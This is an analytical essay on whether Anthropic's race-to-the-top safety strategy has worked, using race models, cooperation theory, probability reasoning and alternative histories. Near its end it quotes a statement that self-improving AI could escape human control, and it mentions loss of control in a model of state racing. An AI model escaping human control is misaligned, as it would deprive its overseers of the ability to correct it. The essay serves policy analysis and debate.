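# How to judge whether Anthropic's race-to-the-top strategy has worked

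## What Anthropic claims, and the four statements that must all be true

Anthropic is an American company that builds large AI models and sells access to them. Its best-known product is the chatbot Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, now its chief executive and president. Fortune reports that the founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products and too little on safety. Anthropic has since become a very large business itself. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November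 2026.

Anthropic thinks AI is dangerous and builds it anyway. Its standard explanation is that building frontier AI carefully and publicly leads rival developers to raise their own safety standards. It calls this a race to the top, as opposed to a race to the bottom, in which competing companies cut safety work to move faster or save money. Critics reply that Anthropic has mainly added a strong competitor and sped everyone up.

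Anthropic's legal structure sometimes comes up in this dispute, but it bears on how Anthropic itself behaves, and the race to the top is a claim about how everyone else behaves. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the vote. The stated purpose is AI for the benefit of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that the company also warns investors it cannot assure them of achieving that purpose.

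### Frontier developers and the Responsible Scaling Policy

"Everyone else" here means the other frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind whose models are at or near the highest current capability. The cutoff for the frontier is a matter of convention, and Anthropic suggested one in a 2026 proposal for US regulation, which The Decoder summarised in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

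The example Anthropic most often holds up to these companies is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy it first issued in September 2023. Nobody can write detailed rules for abilities that no model yet has, so Anthropic made conditional promises. If a model reaches a certain capability, such as enough biological skill to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic must have stricter safeguards in place.

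Each set has a number, its AI Safety Level or ASL. ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2 and has two parts, a security standard and a deployment standard. The security standard concerns theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The deployment standard concerns misuse, chiefly by people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that read what a user types and what the model answers and block dangerous content. Its 2024 plans also included vetting for users who need looser settings, slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for patching newly discovered ways around the classifiers. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to define them once it better understood what such models could do.

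From early on, Anthropic intended the policy for others as well as itself. On the policy's revision page, Anthropic (2026) says that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and that it hoped to offer an example others could draw on. The page lists eight versions up to May 2026, including a complete rewrite that February. Anyone who asks whether rivals copied the policy therefore has to say which version they mean.

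### How the strategy should work

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, the post that announced the rewrite, lists four mechanisms by which Anthropic had hoped to change things (Anthropic, 2026).

- **An internal forcing function.** If Anthropic's staff must have safeguards ready before they can launch a model, they will build the safeguards sooner.
- **A race to the top.** Other companies see the policy and introduce similar ones, which in time become industry standards or inform laws.
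- **Consensus about risks.** When a model crosses a capability threshold, Anthropic applies the safeguards itself and takes its evidence to other companies and governments, to persuade them to act too.
- **Later coordination.** Some future safeguards will be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged a security standard aimed at the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic hoped that by the time such measures became necessary, governments would see the danger and help.

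Anthropic judges that the forcing function and the race to the top worked, but that the consensus mostly failed to form and governments moved slowly. The forcing function could succeed fully without changing anything at another company, so its success is not evidence that the race to the top worked.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a broader version that covers much more than one policy document. His premises are that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI and that the risk depends heavily on the choices they make in building it. If both hold, a careful company can do good by taking part, since abstaining would leave the field to others. He concludes that Anthropic should aim to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This standard is demanding because it covers every developer's models and requires comparing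 the actual world with one that nobody can observe.

Amodei names several ways Anthropic can influence the industry. It publishes safety techniques that other companies can use. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which gives rivals who want to hire them a reason to match those practices. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down what drew them to Anthropic. He says that customers and the media sometimes produce a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which should help the public oversee the industry. This last channel does not depend on competition, since a better-informed legislature could regulate a rival that had no wish to imitate anyone. The others rely on what Amodei calls market-like forces, which he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they are decentralised and often implicit and, in his view, underestimated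 for that reason. He may be right, but implicit effects leave few public records, so his claim that the effect is very strong is hard for outsiders to check.

Amodei says explicitly that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But people around Anthropic do make a similar argument. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024 and resigned about three months before publishing an open letter about it, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). As the letter puts it, anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That argument could be right even if no rival changed its practices, because it requires only that Anthropic be the better company to have in the lead. People often make this argument alongside the race to the top, and evidence for one is easily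 taken as evidence for the other.

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for a leading company, because such a company can pull others upward with more force, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

How much this concession weakens Amodei's case depends on how much less pull a company has on its rivals when it isn't leading. In *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reported that Amodei, defending the strategy on X in October 2026, said it only works for a company at the frontier. But he wrote in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, just less powerfully. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Anthropic can pull rivals upward from second place, then leading adds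 only some extra pull, while also adding extra acceleration. Nobody has measured either effect, so Amodei's conclusion that his company has navigated the tension imperfectly but well is a judgement about their relative size.

### Four statements

"The race to the top has worked" sounds like one claim. It contains at least four:

1. Rival developers' safety practices improved.
2. They improved because of Anthropic.
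3. The improvements lower the risk from AI.
4. That reduction outweighs any risk that Anthropic added by making development faster.

Each statement can be false even if the ones before it are true. A rival might publish a safety framework that it would have published anyway, so practices would improve, but not because of Anthropic. Or Anthropic might have prompted the framework, but the rival might have set its thresholds so high that no model ever triggers a safeguard.

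Statement 3 also depends on Amodei's premise that careful work can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz thinks that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that the "top" toward which Anthropic pulls the industry is badly inadequate. If he is right, statements 1 and 2 can be true and still matter little.

Statement 4 can be false even if the other three are true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic. Anthropic's example leads rivals to adopt safeguards that would lower the chance to 8% if the pace of development stayed the same, but the added competition leaves everyone less time to prepare and raises it by 3 percentage points, to 11%. Rivals improved because of Anthropic and the improvements worked, yet the world is more dangerous than it would have been without Anthropic. If the added competition raised the chance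 by only 1 point, the total would be 9% and the strategy would have succeeded. The safeguards are the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only the safeguards cannot tell whether the strategy succeeded.

Because all four statements must be true, there is also a limit to how confident anyone should be in the overall claim. Someone who is 80% sure of statement 1, and 80% sure of each later statement assuming the earlier ones hold, should be about 41% sure that all four are true. Even if one of them is false, Anthropic might have lowered total risk in other ways, such as by doing its own research or by giving customers an alternative to a less careful product. That would vindicate the decision to found the company, but it wouldn't show that a race to the top took place.

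In practice, evidence for the first statement is often used to support all four. Anthropic lists among its policy's successes that the RSP "did encourage" other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards, citing the broadly similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within a few months. This is decent evidence that rivals' practices improved, at least on paper. But the claim that Anthropic encouraged the change falls under statement 2, which requires some reason to think that the two companies would otherwise have done less, or done it later. The timing and similarity of the frameworks are suggestive, but not enough to show this. They also don't show whether the frameworks made any model safer, or how Anthropic's presence affected the pace of development. Anthropic nonetheless concludes that encouraging such frameworks was exactly what it had set out to do, and a reader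 could easily come away thinking that the whole strategy had worked.

Amodei goes further when he writes that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy", a claim that covers all four statements. In support, he says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In October he had listed nine such decisions. One, as Constantin reports, was to withhold its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026, until stronger protections against cyberattacks were ready. If Amodei describes these decisions accurately, they are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says. But with exceptions such as its part in California's AI safety law, SB 53, they concern Anthropic's own conduct, while statement 1 is about other companies.

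### Three accounts of the same events

Most of the dispute is over three explanations for why rivals raised their standards. On the **influence account**, they did so because of Anthropic, through the channels that Amodei describes. On the **common-cause account**, Anthropic and its rivals responded to the same outside pressures, and Anthropic happened to move first. One such pressure is new capabilities, since companies that train similar models run into similar dangers at about the same time. Another is government regulation. Anthropic itself notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A framework issued under such a law is weak evidence that the company was following Anthropic's example.

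These two accounts disagree about statement 2, but each can be partly right. Outside pressure may have ensured that companies would publish something, while Anthropic's text may have shaped what they published and when. Anthropic may also have influenced rivals through the law, since it says that voluntary standards, including its own, helped to inform these rules. If so, a rival that complies with SB 53 is responding directly to the government and indirectly to Anthropic.

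The same ambiguity applies to the newer practice of using embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to the practice in autumn 2026. OpenAI then made the same commitment, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the US government and leading developers, recommended similar steps across the industry. OpenAI's commitment fits well with the idea that Anthropic influenced it, but a company that admits evaluators after the accord might be following Anthropic, the White House, or both.

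The **acceleration account**, which is about statement 4, is the claim that Anthropic's presence made development faster or competition harsher. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report on Zarkesh's letter, summarises his explanation. Pressure from Anthropic may push OpenAI and Google to concentrate more heavily on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Chinese developers may also advance faster through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zarkesh adds that Anthropic's hard line toward competitors and China has hindered cooperation.

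None of this contradicts the influence account. According to Yang's summary, Zarkesh grants that Anthropic has published important alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend) and advanced the debate on regulation. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces rivals to race both toward the "top" and toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Critics like these can accept every example of a rival copying a safeguard and still think the strategy has failed.

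The claim that Anthropic accelerated AI development also has a common-cause problem. Development may have sped up because chips improved and investment grew, and it might have done so without Anthropic. A critic who notes that the field moved faster after Anthropic arrived is relying on the order of events, just as Anthropic does when it notes that rivals published their frameworks after it published its own.

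## What would count as success or failure

The order of events fits every account, so a useful test has to start from what each account predicts. One prediction is that a new competitor makes AI more dangerous, and a mathematical model supporting it predates Anthropic by eight years. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a team would give up for a better chance of building the first powerful AI.

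### A race in which safety only costs

In the model, several teams race to build an AI first. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because the race ends when the winner finishes.

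A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, determines how much skill counts. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and cutting corners can easily decide the race, but when μ is large, the most skilled team usually wins anyway, so cutting corners gains little.

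Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is shortest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. (They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was.) Suppose n teams all choose the same s, so that each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains about εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

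s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. With three teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/3 and the chance of disaster is two in three. Halving the enmity halves that chance to one in three.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table below applies all three formulas with e = 0.5. Only the direction in which the percentages move matters here, and they are not estimates of real danger.

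| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, three teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 63% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 10% | 14% |

Adding a third team raises the danger in four of the six comparisons and lowers it in one. The danger falls in that case because a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only when that capability is low, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

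Several of these results count against a new entrant such as Anthropic, most directly because it adds a team. The exception matters little here, since frontier developers can test each other's released models and so know a good deal about each other. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team chooses a safety level s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is enmity. Each extra team shrinks the average lead, from μ/3 with two teams to μ/4 with three. Anthropic also publishes long evaluations of what its models can do, so rivals learn more, although Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Enmity depends on how the entrant behaves, and Zarkesh's complaint about Anthropic's hard line toward competitors and China amounts to a claim that Anthropic has raised e.

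The race-to-the-top strategy assumes that safety doesn't always lower a team's score, as it does in the 2013 model's c − s. Amodei's account of recruiting implies that a company known for responsible practices hires better people, and if so, some safety raises its score. To add this to the model, suppose that a company recovers a fraction r of the score it loses to safety, through better recruits, more customers or good publicity, so that its score becomes c − (1 − r)s. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the equilibrium level of safety is then μ/(en(1 − r)). If a third team joins two others and its example raises r from 0 to 1/3, safety stays the same, and if r rises further, safety improves. A fifth team joining four others needs to raise r only to 1/5 to keep safety the same.

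This extension is only a sketch, and it shares the original's artificial features, such as a single finish line and teams with identical motives. But it shows that for the strategy to have worked, Anthropic must have made safety easier for every competitor, by enough to offset its own presence in the race.

Companies earn this reward for safety that recruits and customers can see, but the chance of disaster depends on how safe the winner's AI actually is. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives reasons to expect a wide gap between visible and actual safety. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model any better than they can judge the safety of aviation software. Companies may be overconfident about their own systems. And much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, whose losses the company has little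 financial reason to prevent.

### When rivals have reason to reciprocate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, treat careful development as a problem of cooperation. A company cooperates if it keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety, and defects if it doesn't. Companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else.

Whether it pays to cooperate depends on p, the probability that the rival will cooperate too. A company should be careful if

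p × (both careful) + (1 − p) × (careful alone) > p × (careless alone) + (1 − p) × (both careless),

where each bracket stands for the company's payoff in that situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payoffs are 4 if both are careful, 0 for being careful alone, 3 for being careless alone and 1 if both are careless. Then a company should be careful whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. This is a trust dilemma, and evidence that others will reciprocate can solve it. If being careless alone pays 5 instead of 3, no amount of trust helps. Each company does better by being careless whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

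Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a larger gain when everyone does, a smaller loss from cooperating when others don't, a smaller gain from exploiting others' cooperation, and a larger shared loss when nobody cooperates. Anthropic can plausibly improve some of these conditions. Publishing its practices and admitting embedded evaluators give rivals evidence that it is cooperating, and Askell and colleagues stress that this kind of transparency raises trust, which can then build on itself or unravel. The commercial sacrifices that Amodei lists could work the same way. Anthropic's warnings about risk might also convince rivals that they would all lose if everyone were careless.

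But Askell and colleagues also argue that close competition among the leading companies makes cooperation harder, because each company has more to gain by not reciprocating. They cite OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Keeping such a pledge would reduce the number of companies competing, which Anthropic's strategy increased.

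A rival that adopts one of Anthropic's standards may well drop it once it becomes expensive if nothing enforces it, so a better sign of success would be a standard that no longer depends on any company's goodwill. Drug companies gain by getting to market quickly, yet they don't seem to race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. Among voluntary schemes, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. This may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions.

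Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. He strongly believes that today's competition does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, and he does not see the race as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier, which he declined to name, would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He doesn't think it is good for responsible companies to slow down alone when others won't.

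Others disagree, at least about governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. It cites Katzke and Futerman, and Young, who argue that the race is a trust dilemma, because racing makes great-power conflict and loss of control so likely that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. In the paper's model, whether this holds depends on how far ahead the leader is, the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control would be, and the uncertainty about the technology. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the four possible outcomes: both states pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The fourth outcome is close to what Karnofsky expects of companies. According to the article, it ends when the laggard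 comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful.

If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's example can spread safeguards that impose little burden, because a rival may copy those out of self-interest. But it can't by itself spread restraint, since rivals that aren't worried would take advantage of it. The race to the top could then succeed in spreading safeguards and still do nothing about any risk that only a slower pace would reduce.

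### The break-even point

Statement 4, that the reduction in risk outweighs any risk Anthropic added, can be written as a formula. Let a be the fraction by which the standards that Anthropic induced cut the chance of catastrophe, and let b be the fraction by which the acceleration that Anthropic caused raises it. If the chance without Anthropic is R, the chance with Anthropic is R(1 − a)(1 + b). The strategy breaks even when

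(1 − a)(1 + b) = 1.

A 25% rise in risk cancels a 20% cut, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A rise of about 11% cancels a 10% cut, and a doubling cancels a 50% cut. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the cut (a) or the rise (b). In the invented example from the previous section, a was 20%, and b was 37.5% in the bad case and 12.5% in the good one.

Only the risk reduction that Anthropic caused counts toward a. Suppose rivals' new standards cut the risk by 30%, but half of that reduction would have happened without Anthropic. The risk is then 70% of its original level, when it would have been 85% without Anthropic. This makes a about 18%, and an acceleration effect of 21% would cancel it. Someone who credited Anthropic with the whole reduction would think the canceling effect was 43%. Likewise, only the acceleration that Anthropic caused counts toward b. Both quantities depend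 on what would have happened without Anthropic, so we can't determine either from the historical record alone.

They also affect each other. Faster development leaves less time to put standards in place, so a high b may lower a.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic runs two races at once. If the "top" is as inadequate as he thinks, *a* is small, while the race toward superintelligence adds to *b*. If *a* is only 5%, a rise of 5.3% cancels it. Someone who shares Amodei's premise that careful work can make the risk very small will put *a* much higher, and may find the same *b* acceptable. Part of the dispute about Anthropic is therefore about how hard it is to make AI safe, and evidence about how rivals behaved won't settle that.

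Amodei argues that the race to the top works better for a company at the frontier. Outsiders can check this claim more easily than most. If he is right, rivals should copy Anthropic faster, or copy more demanding practices, when it leads than when it trails. The example Anthropic cites most often doesn't fit this very well. Anthropic issued the RSP six months before it released Claude 3 Opus, the model that by its own account pushed the frontier, so any influence the policy had on rivals in those months did not come from being at the frontier. This is only one case, and the policy's influence may have grown since.

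### How much one observation is worth

To weigh a piece of evidence between the influence account and the common-cause account, one can ask how likely each account makes it.

Suppose a rival's safety framework was 90% likely if the influence account is true and 70% likely if the common-cause account is true, since new capabilities and government requests would probably have prompted one anyway. In 200 worlds, 100 of each kind, the framework would appear in 90 influence worlds and 70 common-cause worlds. Someone who thought the two accounts equally likely before learning of the framework should then think the influence account is 90/160, or about 56%, likely, which is only slightly more than 50%.

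Suppose instead that a rival adopts an unusual practice of Anthropic's that costs the rival money and that no government has requested. Most such practices don't spread, so this might be only 30% likely even on the influence account, and 5% likely on the common-cause account. The probability of the influence account then rises from 50% to 30/35, or about 86%. The more surprising event is much better evidence because the strength of evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 6 here and about 1.3 for the framework. These probabilities are invented too, and people who disagree about Anthropic could usefully argue about what they should be.

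The conclusion also depends on starting beliefs. A sceptic who initially gave the influence account a 10% probability would raise it to 40% after learning of the unusual practice, and could reasonably remain unconvinced.

The same method applies when something fails to happen. Had the rival published no framework, belief in the influence account should have dropped from 50% to 25%, because that would happen in 10 of the influence worlds and 30 of the common-cause worlds. If the rival never adopts the unusual practice, belief should drop only to about 42%. So a missing framework would have counted heavily against the race to the top, although the published one is only weak evidence that it worked.

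It is easy to count the same evidence several times. Five independent observations, each 90% likely on one account and 70% likely on the other, would together raise a 50% belief in the first account to about 78%. But if a single law prompted five companies to publish frameworks, the five frameworks provide little more evidence than one. Selection is also a problem, because Anthropic has a reason to publicise the cases in which rivals followed it, and its critics have a reason to publicise the others. A reader who sees a list of such cases should ask how likely it is that someone could have compiled it even if the account it supports were false.

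The claim that Anthropic sped up the field needs its own assessment, because it can be true alongside either of the other accounts. This means comparing how likely an observation would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. For example, a rival's launch shortly after one of Anthropic's is weak evidence for the claim if companies launch models every few weeks anyway.

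### Criteria that others have proposed

One commenter on a web forum listed four goals for an ideal Anthropic, which were to make substantial progress on technical safety research, use its voice to make people take AI risk more seriously, support safety regulation, and avoid substantially accelerating the AI race. The commenter judged that the real company had made a little progress on research and done the opposite of the other three. The commenter thought that to justify its existence, Anthropic should offset each advance in capabilities with substantial progress on the first three goals. A reply suggested that Anthropic could deliberately stay somewhat behind its competitors and still make money, and that if it couldn't survive that way, closing would probably be a good thing.

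Nathan Calvin, a critic who scrutinises AI companies on safety grounds, listed actions by Anthropic that he found hard to reconcile with its stated concerns, including deals for $500 billion of computing, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, the 2026 rewrite of the RSP, and a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. In an October 2026 reply, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the RSP changes and treated the spending as ordinary business. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but said that his own list of costly decisions far outweighed Calvin's.

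Amodei's list, the commenter's four points and Calvin's list are all mostly about Anthropic's own conduct. Anthropic could have done most of what Calvin objects to and still have raised standards across the industry. These criteria are better for judging whether Anthropic is a responsible company, or whether its existence is good for the world, than whether its strategy for influencing others has worked.

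Karnofsky comes closer to a test of the strategy. He used to expect companies to compete over the text of their safety policies, and the text to make them behave better. He has moved toward a view in which companies adopt policies, some of them do good things in the spirit of those policies because they have staff who believe in them, and the others try to match whatever is visible. He hopes that rivals will copy the risk reports and the roadmap of planned safety work that Anthropic introduced with the rewrite, and that they will seek outside review. He also expects them to face pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's versions, though he says the strength of this pressure depends on how worried people are about AI in general.

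This prediction will have failed if rivals publish nothing similar in the next few years, or publish thin documents and suffer no consequences. Either result would mean Karnofsky's mechanism isn't working. His account also implies that the strategy should be judged by what companies do under their frameworks, rather than by the number of frameworks or their wording.

Another critic asked Anthropic's employees whether they could write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. Scientists register predictions before an experiment for a similar reason. People who choose the standard after seeing the results can adjust it to fit, and employees whose pay and friendships depend on the company have strong reasons to do so. Critics could do the same exercise by stating what a rival would have to do before they accepted that Anthropic had influenced it.

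### Whether Anthropic has stated a failure condition

Anthropic does not appear to have published a failure condition for the race to the top, meaning an observation that would lead it to conclude the strategy had failed, though it has published several things that resemble one.

In March 2023 Anthropic said that if making advanced AI safe turned out to be extremely hard or impossible, it would gather the evidence and sound the alarm. It would act as though this might be true until it had good reason to think otherwise. But this condition is about the technical problem, and Anthropic gave no threshold for deciding that it had been met.

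The original RSP came closer to describing failure. Its promises to hold back a model until safeguards were ready concerned Anthropic's own models, but Karnofsky says the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. In that situation the race to the top would have failed, at least for those commitments, and Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its own.

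In 2026 Anthropic dropped what many readers of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had taken as a commitment to pause alone if necessary. Karnofsky says the main reason was to fix flaws in the policy's design, and he also says he doesn't believe such a policy will make any frontier company pause or slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, the most demanding part of the RSP never spread to other companies. Anthropic still listed the race to the top among the policy's successes when it announced the rewrite. Under the new version, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and explain what it did to alert the public, but no finding about competitors obliges it to change course.

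Amodei's 2026 essays add little on this point. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that in September Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, admitting embedded evaluators, while slowing down depended on other companies and governments. In his November essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. The promise also covers only Anthropic's own models. If those were safe but rivals ignored Anthropic's example and its presence sped them up, the strategy would have failed without the promise requiring Anthropic to stop.

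Karnofsky has written a private document on when he thinks a company should pause alone, and has said he may adapt it for publication. He has very low confidence that he could state those circumstances precisely enough for a company to commit to them, because they depend on things like the political climate and who would find the evidence convincing. That is a reasonable argument against promising to pause, but a weaker one against publishing a failure condition, since Anthropic could say what it would accept as evidence of failure without promising a particular response.

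## Compared with what: the alternative histories

Amodei's standard is that the overall risk from AI should be lower than if Anthropic did not exist. His critics often measure the company against a different alternative history without saying which. Four histories come up repeatedly, and each helps judge a different decision. The table gives an invented chance of catastrophe for each, assuming a 10% chance in the actual world.

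| Alternative history | Decision it tests | Invented chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody founds Anthropic, and its staff work elsewhere | Founding the company | 12% |
| Anthropic exists but stays behind the frontier | Competing for the lead | 9% |
| Anthropic competes at the frontier but publishes no RSP | Publishing the policy | 11% |
| Anthropic keeps its implied commitment to pause alone | Dropping that commitment | 8% |

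If the numbers in the table are right, Amodei is correct that the world is safer with Anthropic in it, and the RSP helped too. But critics who think Anthropic should have stayed behind the frontier, or should have kept its commitment, are also correct. They and Amodei could accept every number and still disagree, because each compares what Anthropic did with a different alternative.

### Nobody founds Anthropic

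A history without Anthropic would still include its people. The founders worked at OpenAI in 2020, and they might have stayed there, moved to Google, or gone into universities or government. Amodei's argument assumes that somebody else would build AI anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

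One forum writer argues that Anthropic's founders sped up AI from the start. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, the writer says Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when people considered a model trained on a few dozen chips large. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. In January 2020 four of Anthropic's seven future founders co-wrote a paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with more data, computing and size. The writer thinks the paper showed competitors where to invest, and guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, largely because of this group.

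Even if all of that is right, it counts against what the founders did at OpenAI and is only weak evidence about whether they should have left. GPT-3 came out in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so it would have come out even if nobody had founded Anthropic. If anything, the evidence supports Amodei's case for leaving, because people who pushed so hard for scale at OpenAI would probably have kept pushing had they stayed.

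Similarly, Hao's reporting on Google implies that the first rush of investment would have happened without Anthropic. Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing for one giant model and changed their minds only when ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot that year and had no product on the market then. Any acceleration that Anthropic caused must have come later, once Claude was a serious competitor.

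One commenter conceded to the forum writer that GPT-3 sped up AI development with no direct safety benefit, but argued that it was better to start scaling sooner. Because chips keep improving, the commenter reasoned, a field that started later would have advanced more abruptly, with less time to study each generation of models. The writer answered that the race after ChatGPT also drew money into chip development, which weakens the argument, but admitted not knowing how to model this.

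Another defender objects to comparing Anthropic with nothing, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still exist without it. This defender doubts that those two alone would have worked as closely with the UK's AI Security Institute, or that safety research could have expected as much money. The same reasoning applies to the claim that Anthropic sped up AI development. Its investors could have backed OpenAI, and many of its engineers would have taken jobs at a rival. If nearly all the talent and money had gone to rivals, development might have been about as fast, with one fewer competitor but fewer people asking for caution. The defender's own view of whether Anthropic has been good for the world is "Uncertain".

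*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic's real plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pausing to spend its lead on alignment research, and then finishing the job. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed, but credits Anthropic with having "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices. A critic has no obvious motive to exaggerate this, so the concession is stronger evidence than the same claim from Anthropic would be. It is still one person's judgement, and it covers only some practices.

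The biggest unknown is where Anthropic's staff would have gone if the company had not existed. If half had left the industry, frontier development would have lost many skilled people, and the case that Anthropic accelerated it would look much stronger than if they had all joined OpenAI. Their recollections can't settle this, because someone who chose Anthropic over Google in 2022 may not know what they would have done without that option.

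### Anthropic stays behind the frontier

Several people say that something like this was once the plan. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern got the same impression from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but sell access only to second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to release a better model before catching up. The release of Claude 3 in March 2024 did not fit this plan, though Gwern thought that the releases of the first two Claude models had.

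Some Anthropic employees later told a critic that this was never an explicit commitment, and was more like the company's working priorities at the time. The critic thought that listeners might have heard more than Amodei meant, that he might have changed his mind, or that he might have been deliberately vague in a way that reassured an important backer. Without a written record, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The answer affects how far to trust Anthropic's other assurances, but not whether staying behind would have been safer.

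If Anthropic had trailed its rivals, it could have studied advanced models and published its methods without giving them a new product to beat. It would also have avoided, at least in part, one objection to its strategy. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group, reproduces a statement it signed on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market listing. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

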